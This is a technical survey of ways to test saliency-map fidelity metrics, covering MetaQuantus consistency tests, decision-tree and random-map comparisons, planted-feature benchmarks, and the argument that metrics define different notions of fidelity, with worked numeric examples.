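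## The second view: a metric must also react to disruption

A metric that gave every saliency map a score of 0.7 would be consistent but useless. Hedström and colleagues therefore also require a metric to react to disruption. They accept that nobody can check a metric's validity without the correct maps (the Challenge of Unverifiability), but argue that researchers can still describe behaviour that no good metric should show. Their framework, MetaQuantus, tests for two failures: scores that change when the network's prediction stays the same, and scores that stay the same when the prediction changes. They warn that a metric can pass both tests without being valid.

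### Minor and disruptive changes

MetaQuantus changes either the image or the network's weights, because a researcher can see directly what each change does to the prediction. A change is minor if the network still predicts the same class, and disruptive if it predicts a different one. For images, Hedström and colleagues suggest adding a random number between −0.001 and 0.001 to each pixel value as a minor change, and a number between 0 and 1 as a disruptive one. For the network, they multiply every weight by a random number that is very close to 1 for a minor change and varies widely for a disruptive one. The saliency method then makes a new map, and the metric scores it.

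Four numbers summarise what happens to the scores:

- Intra-consistency under minor changes is the average p-value from a test of whether the scores have shifted. A high value means no clear shift.
- Intra-consistency under disruption is 1 minus the same average, so a high value means a clear shift.
- Inter-consistency under minor changes is the share of ranks that stay the same when the metric ranks the saliency methods on each image.
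- Inter-consistency under disruption is the share of scores that get worse.

Meta-consistency, MC, is the mean of the four, and the stated ideal is 1.

The p-values come from the Wilcoxon signed-rank test. It ranks the changes in score by size, ignoring their direction, and adds up the ranks of the rises and of the falls. The p-value is the probability of a split at least this uneven if every change were equally likely to be a rise or a fall. Here is a made-up case with two saliency methods, five images and one change of each kind, where higher scores are better:

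| | Image 1 | Image 2 | Image 3 | Image 4 | Image 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, original | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.80 |
| A, minor change | 0.61 | 0.48 | 0.73 | 0.36 | 0.85 |
| A, disruption | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.35 | 0.20 | 0.35 |
| B, original | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.60 | 0.38 | 0.70 |
| B, minor change | 0.49 | 0.51 | 0.57 | 0.42 | 0.65 |
| B, disruption | 0.30 | 0.19 | 0.20 | 0.48 | 0.20 |

After the minor change, A's rises have ranks 1, 3 and 5, totaling 9, and its falls have ranks 2 and 4, totaling 6. Of the 32 possible patterns of rises and falls, 26 are at least this uneven, so the p-value is 0.81. B's changes mirror A's and give the same p-value, so the first component is 0.81. After the disruption, all of A's scores fall (p = 0.06), and all of B's fall except the one that changes least (p = 0.125). These p-values average 0.09, so the second component is 0.91. The minor change puts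 B ahead of A on images 2 and 4, so six of the ten ranks stay the same and the third component is 0.60. Nine of the ten scores fall after the disruption, so the fourth is 0.90. MC is the mean of the four components, 0.80.

### Results on ImageNet

Hedström and colleagues tested ten metrics, two for each of five properties that a good map might have. Their ImageNet experiments used 206 photographs, one standard network and three saliency methods. The table shows five of the metrics, with each component averaged over the image test and the weight test.

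| | Intra, minor | Intra, disruption | Inter, minor | Inter, disruption | MC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel-Flipping | 0.52 | 0.85 | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.698 |
| Model Parameter Randomisation | 0.46 | 0.74 | 0.96 | 0.63 | 0.697 |
| Max-Sensitivity | 0.48 | 0.80 | 0.93 | 0.23 | 0.610 |
| Complexity | 0.20 | 0.88 | 1.00 | 0.17 | 0.562 |
| Faithfulness Correlation | 0.51 | 0.57 | 0.34 | 0.51 | 0.480 |

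Pixel-Flipping, an older name for the deletion test, had the highest MC of the ten metrics. Faithfulness Correlation, which works like Sensitivity-n by removing random sets of pixels, had the lowest. Model Parameter Randomisation checks whether randomising the weights changes a map, and Max-Sensitivity measures how much the map changes when the image changes slightly.

Faithfulness Correlation's MC of 0.48 is barely higher than pure noise would score. If a metric's scores were random, with the same distribution before and after every change, its p-values would average 0.5, a third of its ranks would stay the same by luck, and half of its scores would fall, giving an MC of about 0.46. On three datasets of digits and clothing, Faithfulness Correlation's scores did shift after disruption, but its ranks were still only slightly more stable than chance. The metric used random pixel sets and random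 replacement colours, so its scores would also vary on reruns with an unchanged image. MetaQuantus can't separate that random error from the effect of the minor change.

Hedström and colleagues also tried 12 settings of this metric, with three replacement values and four set sizes, and found similar MC scores throughout. They contrast this with earlier findings that the settings matter a lot. These results may not conflict, since two settings can be equally stable and still rank the saliency methods differently.

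Complexity shows most clearly what MC leaves out. *Evaluating Local Explainability Metrics for Machine Learning Models on Tabular Data* (2026) describes the calculation, which turns each feature's relevance into a share of the total and takes the entropy of the shares. A map with all its relevance on one pixel gets 0, and a map that spreads it evenly over $n$ pixels gets $\ln n$, the worst possible score. The metric measures how concentrated a map is and was not meant to measure fidelity. Its inter-consistency under minor changes was 1.000 on both tests, presumably because some saliency methods always make more concentrated maps than others. Under disruption, its inter-consistency was 0.225 on one test and 0.122 on the other.

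That low reaction isn't necessarily a fault, because a ruined network can still have a concentrated map. But Complexity's overall MC is higher than Faithfulness Correlation's, so someone choosing a fidelity metric by MC alone would pick Complexity. Hedström and colleagues avoid this mistake by picking the best metric for each property separately, which requires deciding beforehand what each metric measures.

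The tests did find a weakness in metrics that compare a map with an outline of the object. These metrics hardly reacted to disruption, which Hedström and colleagues suggest is because a large outline gives almost any map a good score. They reacted more strongly on images where the outline covered only a quarter of the picture, which supports this explanation.

### Two deliberately bad metrics

To check the framework itself, Hedström and colleagues built two metrics that ignore the image, the network and the map. The first returns the same scores every time. It got 1 on both components for minor changes and 0 on both for disruption, as they had predicted.

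The second bad metric draws random scores, from a low range before any change and from a higher range afterwards. Under minor changes, its intra-consistency was about 0.015, and its ranks stayed the same 25% of the time, as expected by chance with four methods. Under disruption, its intra-consistency was about 0.98 because the scores had shifted, even though none had fallen. They conclude that researchers need both kinds of test, since each bad metric did well on part of one.

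The separate components show that both metrics are flawed, but their average, MC, is much less reliable. The constant metric's MC is 0.5, which is higher than Faithfulness Correlation's 0.480 on ImageNet. The random metric's MC is only 0.31, but that depends on which range its scores start in. If they started in the higher range and dropped after every change, minor or disruptive, the last component would rise from 0 to almost 1 and MC would be about 0.56, the same as Complexity's.

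### A useless metric that passes and a good one that fails

Two further examples follow from the definitions, not from published critiques. In the first, the metric's score is the network's probability for the class it originally predicted. If that probability is 0.90 for "dog", a minor change will usually leave it near 0.90. A disruptive change makes the network predict another class, so the probability of "dog" might fall to 0.05. The score is stable under noise and reacts to disruption, but it doesn't depend on the saliency map.

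All saliency methods would tie on every image, but adding 0.001 to one method's scores and 0.002 to another's would break the ties the same way each time. Three of the four components would then be close to 1. Even if the fourth, intra-consistency under minor changes, were 0, MC would be about 0.75, higher than any metric's MC on ImageNet. The two deliberately bad metrics couldn't reveal this problem, because their scores depended on neither the network nor the map.

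Real metrics may be affected too. The Pixel-Flipping curve starts at the network's output for the original class, so once disruption has lowered that output, the area under the curve will usually be smaller for any map. A smaller area counts as better, so the score should appear to improve. Yet the metric's inter-consistency under disruption was 0.574 on one test and 0.863 on the other, the highest value any metric got. Hedström and colleagues say they reverse the comparison for some metrics where low scores are good, and give robustness metrics as the example. If they didn't reverse it for Pixel-Flipping, its good result may mostly reflect the network's lost confidence.

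In the second example, a good metric fails the disruption test. Suppose a model has the output $2x_1 + x_2 + 0.5x_3$ and predicts "yes" if the output is positive. Every input is 1, and removing a feature sets it to 0. Gradient times input gives the map (2, 1, 0.5). Removing each feature alone lowers the output by exactly these amounts, so the faithfulness score F is 1. Multiplying the first weight by −2 lowers the output from 3.5 to −2.5. This changes the prediction, so the disruption counts. The new map is (−4, 1, 0.5), which is also exactly right, so F is still 1.

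F should not fall here, because the new map describes the new model perfectly. But F would score 0 on both of MetaQuantus's disruption components. Hedström and colleagues partly acknowledge this problem. They note that nobody can check how saliency methods behave under disruption, and they justify expecting scores to fall by imagining a method whose original score is already close to its maximum. In practice, they don't expect the share of falling scores to reach 1.

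A small change to the procedure would deal with both examples. A researcher could score both the old map and the new one against the disrupted model. In the linear example, F is −0.91 for the old map and 1 for the new one, while the confidence score is the same for both.

### What an average p-value can show

Because of how the test works, an ideal p-value of 1 is also wrong for any metric with some random variation. If two sets of scores differ only by random error, every p-value between 0 and 1 is about equally likely, so the average is about 0.5. On ImageNet, 15 of the 20 values for intra-consistency under minor changes lie between 0.45 and 0.60, as we would expect from metrics whose scores rise as often as they fall. A metric that got 0.5 here and was perfect otherwise would have an MC of 0.875.

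A p-value is also a poor measure of the size of a change. In the worked example, making all the minor changes ten times larger would move some scores by 0.5, but the p-values would still be 0.81. With many images, a tiny shift in one direction can push the p-value close to 0. That may have happened to Complexity on 1,024 handwritten digits, where intra-consistency under minor changes was 0.009 on one test although the ranking of the saliency methods never changed. *Evaluating Feature Attribution Methods in the Image Domain* compares noise with total variance, which at least measures how large the variation is.

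Because earlier studies had found that fidelity metrics agree poorly, Hedström and colleagues also correlated the four components of different metrics, rather than their scores for maps. Metrics meant to measure the same property had more similar components, though the correlations varied greatly. This is weak evidence that the metrics measure the same thing, because two metrics can be equally stable and equally reactive but disagree about every map.

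### Later work

In *Evaluate with the Inverse*, Eiras-Franco, Hedström and Höhne (2025) propose subtracting the score of a reversed map from the original map's score. Reversing a map gives the feature with the highest relevance the lowest value, and so on. For example, (0.1, −0.1, 9, 4) becomes (4, 9, −0.1, 0.1). The subtraction was intended to show how a map compares with the alternatives, but it also removes any part of a score that doesn't depend on the map. The confidence score would become 0.90 − 0.90, or zero, for every map. Complexity would also become zero, because reversing a map only rearranges its values.

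On one of two datasets, subtracting the reversed map's score raised Pixel-Flipping's MC to 0.801, compared with 0.579 when subtracting a random map's score. The gain came mainly from inter-consistency under disruption. In a separate comparison of the two subtractions, reversal had little advantage for Faithfulness Correlation, which Eiras-Franco and colleagues attribute to the metric's instability. Reversal also wouldn't correct a metric that gives maps higher scores for following edges, because the reversed map would score low and subtracting its score would leave the bias in place.

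Eiras-Franco and colleagues also checked whether the new score ranks maps in the same order as the old one. For a small model with ten features, they tried all 3,628,800 possible orderings, and the new score kept the original order for 85% of pairs. This agreement is useful to someone who trusts the original metric, but it can't show whether the original metric is trustworthy.

Miró-Nicolau, Jaume-i-Capó and Moyà-Alcover (2024), in *Meta-evaluating stability measures*, object that MetaQuantus depends on axioms about how metrics should behave. They prefer cases where the right score is known in advance. Max-Sensitivity correctly gave a perfect 0.000 to exact explanations of a decision tree, but it gave 0.011 to maps of random noise, where they expected 1.0. MetaQuantus had ranked robustness metrics, including Max-Sensitivity, among the best overall, although the component scores already showed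 a problem. On ImageNet, Max-Sensitivity's inter-consistency under disruption was 0.023 on one of the two tests.

The 0.011 is puzzling. Under Miró-Nicolau and colleagues' formula, two independent noise maps of 1,000 pixels should differ by about 45, and the formula doesn't make 1.0 the worst possible score. They attribute the result to the small neighbourhood in which the metric compares maps, but that shouldn't matter if every map is fresh noise. Some detail of the scaling or the code may have contributed.

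Other researchers test a metric by changing the map directly, which MetaQuantus doesn't do. *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* (2026) examines Average Drop, which multiplies the image by the map and measures how much confidence the network loses. A map of all ones leaves the image unchanged, so it gets an excellent score. The Complexity metric penalises that map, so a combined metric called ADCC includes both. But the paper reports that naive maps can score well on both at once.

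*Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026) lists three choices that still affect removal tests: the size of the removed regions, what replaces them, and whether the test measures the network's confidence in the predicted class or the correct one. MetaQuantus holds such choices fixed while it changes the image or the weights. A metric could therefore do well on all four components and still rank the saliency methods differently if those choices changed.

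## The third view: test metrics on models whose workings are known

Researchers who hold the third view want to test saliency metrics the way people test a scale with standard weights. They set up a case in which they know the correct map, or which of two maps is better, and check whether the metric's scores match. This tests validity directly and can reveal errors that no consistency check would find. For example, the edge metric described earlier would give a poor score to the correct map of a model that ignores edges.

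The known answer can come from the model, the data or the maps. A researcher can use a model simple enough that she can work out what each output depended on. She can plant a feature in the training images, such as a watermark that reveals the class, and expect the network to rely on it. Or she can take two maps of the same output and make sure one is worse, for example by generating it at random.

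Researchers have long used readable models to test saliency methods. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of ways to evaluate explanations, lists linear models, decision trees and small networks with hand-set weights. Few researchers have used such models to test the metrics.

### Four metrics and a decision tree

*A comprehensive study on fidelity metrics for XAI* (Miró-Nicolau, Jaume-i-Capó and Moyà-Alcover, 2024) tested four metrics on decision trees. A decision tree is a series of yes-or-no questions about single features, such as whether a certain pixel is brighter than 0.3. Each answer leads to another question or to an output.

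They used two synthetic datasets, each with 52,000 images of circles, squares and crosses. The shapes appear on a black background in one dataset and on photographs of textures in the other. For each dataset, they trained a tree on 50,000 images to predict a number calculated from how many shapes of each kind the image contains. They then made maps for the other 2,000 images. Each map marks the pixels that the tree tested on its way to the output, weighted by impurity, which is how mixed the training examples were at that point in the tree.

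Miró-Nicolau and colleagues treat these maps as having perfect fidelity, so they count any imperfect score as the metric's error. Region Perturbation is another name for AOPC in MoRF order, and Faithfulness Estimate is another name for F. Infidelity, the only new metric, multiplies the relevance of the changed pixels by the size of the change, then averages the squared difference between this product and the actual change in output.

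| | Score they expect | Black background | Textured background |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness Correlation | 1 | 0.79 | 0.30 |
| Faithfulness Estimate (F) | 1 | 0.78 | 0.49 |
| Region Perturbation (AOPC) | 1 | 0.22 | 0.23 |
| Infidelity | 0 | 5.99 | 86,300,000 |

They conclude that the metrics are not "reliable" enough for real use, but the right word is "valid". They compared scores with known answers, which tests validity, and never rescored a map to see whether the result would repeat. They also write that all four metrics did worse with textures, but Region Perturbation rose slightly.

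### Are the maps perfect, and what should they score?

If relevance means the effect of replacing one pixel alone, the maps are right to give zero to any pixel the tree never tested, because changing only that pixel can't change the output. The weights on the other pixels are harder to defend. They are based on impurity, which describes the training examples that reached a certain point in the tree and doesn't necessarily match what the pixel did for the image in question.

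A small tree shows the difference. It first tests pixel A, which is white in half of the training images. If A is white, the tree tests B, and if A is black, it tests C. The output is 1 if the second pixel tested is white and 0 if it is black. B is white in 90% of the images where it is tested, and C in 20%.

When all three pixels of an image are white, the tree tests A and B and outputs 1. The training outputs have a variance of 0.25 at the first test and 0.09 at the second, so the impurity map is (0.25, 0.09, 0). But turning A black leaves the output at 1, because the tree then tests C, which is white. Turning B black lowers the output to 0. The effects of replacing one pixel at a time are (0, 1, 0), so F is about −0.16 for a map that the experiment would count as perfect. This score is correct, because F measures the effects of single replacements and the impurity map doesn't show them.

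So when F falls short of 1, either the metric or the weights may be wrong. The same is true of the drop from 0.78 to 0.49. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues attribute the drop to the black patches, which look more out of place on a texture than on a black background. That is plausible, but the two datasets also produced different trees, and impurity may be a worse guide to the second tree.

The expected score of 1 for Region Perturbation is wrong. AOPC is the average fall in output, so its maximum depends on where the output starts and how far it can fall. If a tree's output starts at 0.5 and the first replacement permanently reduces it to zero, AOPC is just under 0.5. The values these trees predict can't exceed 0.92 even in the training data. An average of 0.22 might be close to the best any map could achieve or far below it, and nobody can tell which without scoring other maps of the same images.

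Infidelity has a different problem. It compares relevance with changes in output, so the map must be in the same units as the output. Multiplying every relevance score by ten changes Infidelity, although the pixels keep the same ranking and relative scores. Impurity weights are not in units of output, so we have no reason to expect them to score zero. The average of 86 million is also a poor summary, because the worst image scored 47.8 billion, more than a quarter of the total for all 2,000 images.

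The experiment shows that these metrics can give poor scores to maps that mark exactly the pixels the tree used, so an F of 0.49 doesn't necessarily mean that a map is half wrong. It doesn't show that the metrics would rank the wrong map higher when comparing two.

### Good maps against random ones

Comparing two maps avoids most of these difficulties. Suppose we move the impurity map's weights to pixels that the tree never tested. The moved map is worse under almost any definition of relevance, so a valid metric should score it lower. We can make this comparison without knowing what a perfect map would score, or in which units.

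The damage has to be large, though, because a smaller change might not make the map worse. For example, swapping the weights of A and B in the small tree would bring the map closer to the effects of replacing single pixels.

Chan, Kong and Liang (2022), in *A Comparative Study of Faithfulness Metrics for Model Interpretability Methods*, built a test on such pairs. They define a metric's diagnosticity as the probability that it prefers the more faithful of two maps:

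$$D(F) = P(u \succ_F v \mid u \succ v)$$

Here $F$ stands for any metric, not only the faithfulness score. The expression $u \succ v$ means that map $u$ is more faithful than map $v$, and $u \succ_F v$ means that the metric scores $u$ as more faithful. $D$ is estimated by counting how often the metric ranks the more faithful map higher across many pairs.

Their maps score the words of film reviews and news articles. In each pair, one map comes from a saliency method and the other consists of random numbers between 0 and 1. They used 8,000 pairs for each of three datasets and two classifiers, one built on the language model BERT and the other a small convolutional network. The table gives averages over the datasets.

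| Metric | What it measures | BERT | Convolutional |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehensiveness | Fall in output without the top words | 77% | 76% |
| Sufficiency | Fall in output with only the top words | 74% | 75% |
| Monotonicity | Whether output rises as more important words are added | 73% | 75% |
| Correlation | Importance against output without each word | 67% | 71% |
| Fraction of tokens | Share of words to remove before the class changes | 68% | 64% |
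| Most informative token | Whether removing the top word changes the class | 8% | 10% |

Even the best metric rated the random map at least as good as the other map in almost a quarter of the pairs, a poor result on a test that should be easy.

The 8% in the last row makes the metric look far worse than it is. The metric has only two possible scores, so most pairs end in a tie, and a tie counts as a failure. Suppose removing the top word changes the class for 10% of real maps and 3% of random ones, independently. The metric then ranks the real map higher in 9.7% of pairs and the random one higher in 2.7%, and the rest are ties. Its diagnosticity is about 10%, but it is right in 78% of the pairs that don't tie. It would still be of little use for choosing between two particular maps, because they would usually tie.

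Chan and colleagues also can't be certain that a real saliency method beats random numbers on every text, so they assume only that it very probably does. They prove that if this assumption fails with probability $\varepsilon$, the estimated diagnosticity is off by at most $\varepsilon$. For example, if one in ten real maps were worse than its random partner, the error would be at most 0.1. They don't measure $\varepsilon$, but they suggest using transparent models in future work to eliminate it.

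Another problem is that some of the real maps come from the same procedure as the metric. Word omission, one of the six saliency methods, scores each word by how much the output falls without it. By the formula in the paper, the correlation metric is F applied to words, so it compares a map with exactly those falls. Word omission therefore gets a perfect 1, so it always beats random numbers. If each method supplied a sixth of the pairs, the metric's 67% on BERT drops to about 60% when word omission is excluded.

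*Incorporating Attribution Importance for Improving Faithfulness Metrics* (2023) applied the same test to normalised versions of comprehensiveness and sufficiency, which averaged 0.39 and 0.35. It also tested "soft" versions, which remove part of each word's representation instead of whole words. The higher a word's importance in the saliency map, the more of it soft comprehensiveness removes and soft sufficiency keeps. The soft versions scored 0.53 and 0.46. Scores depended more on the task than on the saliency method, so a metric that does well on film reviews may do badly on medical abstracts.

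### Changing what the model knows

In *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics*, Zaman and Srivastava (2025) tested metrics for the explanations that language models write, but their design could also work for saliency maps. They made their pairs of explanations by changing the model, because random words would hardly pass as a written explanation, whereas random numbers can easily serve as a comparison for a saliency map.

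For example, one copy of the model is altered to treat Rihanna as a researcher, and another to treat her as a lawyer. Both should answer no to the question "Is Rihanna a singer?", but for different reasons. An explanation that mentions research is faithful to the first copy and unfaithful to the second, so a good metric should score it higher for the first.

In tests on two models with 7 and 9 billion parameters, most metrics did no better than guessing on at least some of the four tasks. The best metric rewords the model's written reasoning and checks that the answer stays the same. It scored above 0.50 in all eight combinations of task and model, but significantly so in only five. Ties again affected the results of a metric that cuts the reasoning short, which scored 0.03 on fact-checking when it recorded only whether the answer changed and 0.75 when it recorded the change in probability.

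Zaman and Srivastava also checked whether their alterations had worked by testing which explanation the altered model assigned a higher probability. On fact-checking, it was nearly always the supposedly faithful one. On a task about analogies between capital cities, it was the supposedly faithful one less than half the time. The highest score in the study, 0.94, comes from the capital cities task, for a metric that compares the words that influenced the answer with the words that influenced the explanation. The same metric scored 0.32 on that task with the other model. Little can be learned about the metric from either score, because it is doubtful that the explanations labeled faithful in this task really were.

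### Planted features

Image researchers more often design the data so that it determines which parts of an image should matter. BAM, a 2019 benchmark by Yang and Kim, pastes objects cut from one set of photographs onto scenes from another. One network learns to name the object and a second learns to name the scene, using the same images. CLEVR-XAI (2022), by Arras, Osman and Samek, pairs computer-generated scenes of simple solids with questions such as "What colour is the small sphere?" The outline of the object being asked about serves as the correct saliency map.

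Both benchmarks were designed to compare saliency methods, but a researcher could also use them to test metrics. The test would check whether a metric ranks a map of the object above a map of the background for the object network, and the reverse for the scene network.

The usual objection is that the network may not use the planted feature, or may use other features as well. To find the small sphere, for example, a network may have to compare it with a larger one. A map that marks both spheres would then show correctly what the network uses, but would be scored as wrong because the outline contains only the small sphere. This objection applies less to BAM, which assumes only that the object matters more to the network that names objects than to the network that names scenes.

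Researchers can test the assumption by changing the planted feature and checking whether the output changes. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026) mentions planted shortcuts as a source of known answers for text. If a planted word indicates the class in training, adding it to texts of the other class should change the prediction. When it does, the network uses the word, though it may also use the rest of the text.

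*WOMBAT* (Matuszek, Zieliński and colleagues, 2026) removes the doubt by setting the weights of 14 networks by hand instead of training them. Each network detects one chemical pattern in a molecule, such as a particular group of atoms. The networks made no mistakes on millions of real molecules. If a saliency method marks atoms outside the pattern, the reason can't be that the network learned a shortcut.

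Even here, the known answer depends on a decision about what relevance means. If a molecule contains the pattern twice, Matuszek and colleagues mark both copies as relevant. Removing either copy alone would change nothing, so F would score the benchmark's correct map poorly, as in the example of the two identical wheels.

Their results also depended heavily on the network's final step. They built each network with two versions of this step, which always lead to the same classification. With one version, Integrated Gradients ranked the pattern's atoms above all others in every molecule for 11 of the 14 patterns, but with the other it did so for only one pattern. A metric's performance might also vary this much between models that make the same decisions, and a test on a single transparent model would miss it.

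### Checking the instrument first

When researchers find no relation between saliency scores and measured effects, the scores may be wrong, or the measurement may be too crude to detect a relation that exists. Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026), in *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, used known answers to tell these two explanations apart.

The researchers studied a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that represents the activity inside a language model as a combination of features, only a few of which are active at once. Theirs has 32,768 features and reads one layer of GPT-2 Small, a language model from 2019. A small classifier uses these features to predict whether a film review is positive, and SHAP scores how much each feature contributed to the prediction. To measure a feature's actual effect, they changed it inside GPT-2 and recorded the shift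 in the model's preference for "wonderful" over "awful" as the next word.

Before relying on this measurement, they tested it on edits whose effect was known. Deleting the only positive word from a sentence should lower the preference for "wonderful", and adding a short positive clause to a neutral sentence should raise it. The measurement moved in the expected direction for 77% of deletions and 70% of insertions. Both rates are better than chance, but they still leave many errors on easy cases.

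They then asked whether SHAP gave higher scores to the features that the edit had changed than to randomly chosen ones. A changed feature outranked a random one 79% of the time for insertions but only 52% for deletions (chance is 50%). They suggest that a deletion spreads its effect over many features, each of which changes too little to notice. A simpler explanation may be that SHAP scored the sentence after the edit, when the features that had responded to the deleted word were no longer active. Those features would then have had little to contribute, so low scores for them would be correct.

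The study also gives reason for caution about convergent evidence, which is agreement between different measures of the same thing. With the more complex of the two classifiers, the importance rankings from SHAP and two gradient methods correlated with each other at 0.42 to 0.80, but with the measured effects at only 0.20 to 0.28. Part of the gap may arise because the saliency methods explain the small classifier, whereas the measured effects are on GPT-2. A map could therefore describe the classifier perfectly and still do badly on the test. Xie and Al-Moubayed chose this design deliberately because they wanted to learn about the language model.

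Their order of work is worth copying. A researcher who finds that a metric fails to separate good maps from bad ones should first show that her setup can detect a difference she introduced herself.

### From simple models to ordinary ones

Known answers mostly come from models that nobody would use in a hospital. Tomsett and colleagues stopped using their rule-generated images because the results did not carry over to more complex models. They give no numbers, so readers cannot tell how large the mismatch was or which metrics it affected. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) makes the related point that, for language models, constructed answers hold only relative to the task and the intervention that produced them.

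If a metric scores random maps above correct ones on a decision tree, then it doesn't measure fidelity for every model, and anyone who wants to use it on a large network needs a reason to think that the large network is different. One possible reason is that a tree's output jumps when a pixel crosses a threshold and is otherwise flat, so a metric that depends on small changes in output might suit a smooth network better.

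A pass is much weaker evidence than a failure, because simple models can lack the features that cause problems. For example, the linear model described earlier has output $2x_1 + x_2 + 0.5x_3$, with every input equal to 1. The correct map is (2, 1, 0.5), and both F and AOPC in MoRF order give it the best possible score, so both metrics pass on this model.

Now take the OR example, where the output is $\mathrm{OR}(x_1, x_2) + 0.4x_3$. These are the scores of the two maps described earlier:

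| | F | AOPC, MoRF |
|---|---|---|
| Single replacement (0, 0, 0.4) | 1 | 0.55 |
| Shapley values (0.5, 0.5, 0.4) | −1 | 0.60 |

F rates the first map better by the widest possible margin, while AOPC rates the second better. Shanklin and colleagues call two criteria rank-non-equivalent when they order some pair of explanations in opposite ways, as here. The linear test did not reveal this disagreement because a linear model has no interactions between features. A useful set of test models should therefore include redundant features and features that matter only in combination.

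One known-answer test needs no simple model: anyone can draw a random map for their own network and check that the metric rates it worse than the real ones. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* includes this comparison for a network that classifies breast MRI scans, using the deletion metric, on which lower is better. When black patches replaced the removed ones, random maps averaged 0.355 and the best saliency method 0.346, with overlapping confidence intervals. Another method, HiResCAM, did slightly worse than random. The network's output collapsed at about the same speed whichever patches were blacked out, so the metric barely distinguished between the maps.

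The paper also tested attention masking, which makes the network skip a patch instead of showing it a black one. With masking, random maps averaged 0.512, and every saliency method did clearly better. The paper attributes the earlier failure to fixed replacement colours in general, but its own results don't fully support this. Filling the patches with each scan's darkest value also separated the best method (0.323) from random maps (0.476).

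A hospital could run this check on its own classifier in an afternoon and would learn that black patches are a bad choice for that network, but it still wouldn't know which of the better maps to use. Grad-CAM and Gradient Attention Rollout both scored 0.336 with attention masking, although their maps looked noticeably different on scans without a lesion.

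## The fourth view: settle what fidelity means before measuring it

A hospital that has stopped using black patches still has to choose among metrics, which may rank different maps highest. Shanklin and colleagues argue that more careful measurement won't end the disagreement, because the metrics define different quantities, all of which researchers call fidelity. In their view, a researcher first has to decide what readers should learn from a map, which altered inputs would test that, and how to combine the results.

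### Three choices in every metric

Shanklin and colleagues write the score that a metric gives a map $e$ of an input $x$ as

$$\mathrm{Faith}_{\Sigma}(e; x, s) = \mathcal{A}_{\omega \sim \nu}\left[\,\ell(\omega; s)\,\right]$$

Here $s$ is the model's output for the decision the map explains. Each comparison $\omega$ pairs the original input with an altered copy, and $\nu$ specifies which copies to use and how to weight them. The assessment rule $\ell$ measures how well the model's response to one copy fits the map. The aggregation rule $\mathcal{A}$ combines the assessments, usually by taking their mean. Together, $\nu$, $\ell$ and $\mathcal{A}$ make up a specification, $\Sigma$.

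| Metric | Comparisons | Assessment | Aggregation |
|---|---|---|---|
| AOPC, MoRF | Replace the top region, the top two, and so on | Fall in output | Mean |
| Comprehensiveness | Remove one top-ranked set | Fall in output | Mean |
| Sufficiency | Keep only the top-ranked set | How well the output holds up | Mean |
| Faithfulness Correlation | Replace random sets of $n$ features | Fall in output, paired with the set's total relevance | Correlation |
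| Infidelity | Change the input at random | Squared gap between predicted and actual change | Mean |

The first two metrics differ only in their comparisons. Shanklin and colleagues rewrote eight metrics in this form, and each rewritten version ranks any two maps as the original does.

They also set conditions on what fits the formula. The assessment has to use the model's output, which excludes the hypothetical metric that compares maps with edges. The map has to affect the score, which excludes the metric that only reports the network's confidence. ROAR doesn't fit the formula because it trains a new network. Meeting the conditions doesn't guarantee that a metric is good. AOPC in LeRF order meets them, yet an edge detector got some of its best scores.

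Shanklin and colleagues use a small model to prove that three metrics are rank-non-equivalent, meaning that any two of them rank some pair of maps in opposite orders. The model outputs 20 when all four of its features are present, and replacing one feature at a time lowers the output by 12, 3, 2 and 1. Comprehensiveness and sufficiency use each map's top two features.

| Map | Infidelity (low is good) | Sufficiency (low is good) | Comprehensiveness (high is good) |
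|---|---|---|---|
| (12, 3, 2, 1) | **0** | 19 | 14 |
| (2, 4, 3, 1) | 25.5 | **13** | 15 |
| (2, 1, 4, 3) | 28 | 14 | **19** |

Each metric has a different winner, even though the model is well behaved in that adding a feature never lowers its output. The definition requires only one such case, so the proof doesn't show how often these metrics would conflict on a real network.

### Scoring the two maps of the OR function

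The function $\mathrm{OR}(x_1, x_2) + 0.4x_3$ is simple enough to score by hand. At (1, 1, 1), replacing one feature at a time gives the map (0, 0, 0.4), and the Shapley values are (0.5, 0.5, 0.4).

For AOPC in MoRF order, the single-replacement map ranks $x_3$ first, and removing it lowers the output from 1.4 to 1.0. Removing one of the redundant features leaves the output at 1.0, and removing the other lowers it to 0. The falls from 1.4, starting with 0 before any removal, are 0, 0.4, 0.4 and 1.4, with a mean of 0.55. The Shapley map ranks the redundant pair first, so the outputs are 1.4, 1.4, 0.4 and 0, and the falls are 0, 0, 1.0 and 1.4, with a mean of 0.60. After only one removal, the single-replacement map scores 0.20 and the Shapley map scores 0.

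F is Faithfulness Correlation with sets of one feature. Replacing $x_1$, $x_2$ and $x_3$ one at a time lowers the output by 0, 0 and 0.4, which correlates perfectly with the single-replacement map and perfectly negatively with the Shapley map. With sets of two, the correlations reverse. Replacing $x_1$ and $x_2$ together lowers the output by 1.0, and replacing either of them along with $x_3$ lowers it by 0.4. The single-replacement map assigns these pairs totals of 0, 0.4 and 0.4, while the Shapley map assigns them 1.0, 0.9 and 0.9.

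| Metric | Single replacement | Shapley | Better score |
|---|---|---|---|
| F | 1 | −1 | Single replacement |
| Faithfulness Correlation, pairs | −1 | 1 | Shapley |
| AOPC, one step | 0.20 | 0 | Single replacement |
| AOPC, three steps | 0.55 | 0.60 | Shapley |
| Comprehensiveness, top feature | 0.4 | 0 | Single replacement |
| Comprehensiveness, top two | 0.4 | 1.0 | Shapley |
| Sufficiency, top feature (low is good) | 1.0 | 0.4 | Shapley |
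| Sufficiency, top two (low is good) | 0 | 0.4 | Single replacement |

Each map wins four times. A rerun would give exactly the same scores, so random error can't explain the conflict. Strange inputs can't explain it either, because the function is defined for all eight combinations of its inputs and none is more natural than another.

The winner here changes with settings that researchers often treat as technical details, such as the number of steps or the size of the set. These settings affect how a metric treats the redundant pair. One step of AOPC measures the effect of removing the top feature, and removing $x_1$ or $x_2$ alone does not lower the output. Three steps include the drop after both are removed. A researcher who wants to know which single feature the output depends on has a reason to stop after one step, but that reason comes from her purpose, not from the meaning of "fidelity".

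### Where the disagreement comes from

Shanklin and colleagues distinguish three possible sources of disagreement between metrics:

- Researchers may have rival concepts of fidelity. For one, a map must reflect the network's internal computation, while for another it is enough that removing the marked features lowers the output.
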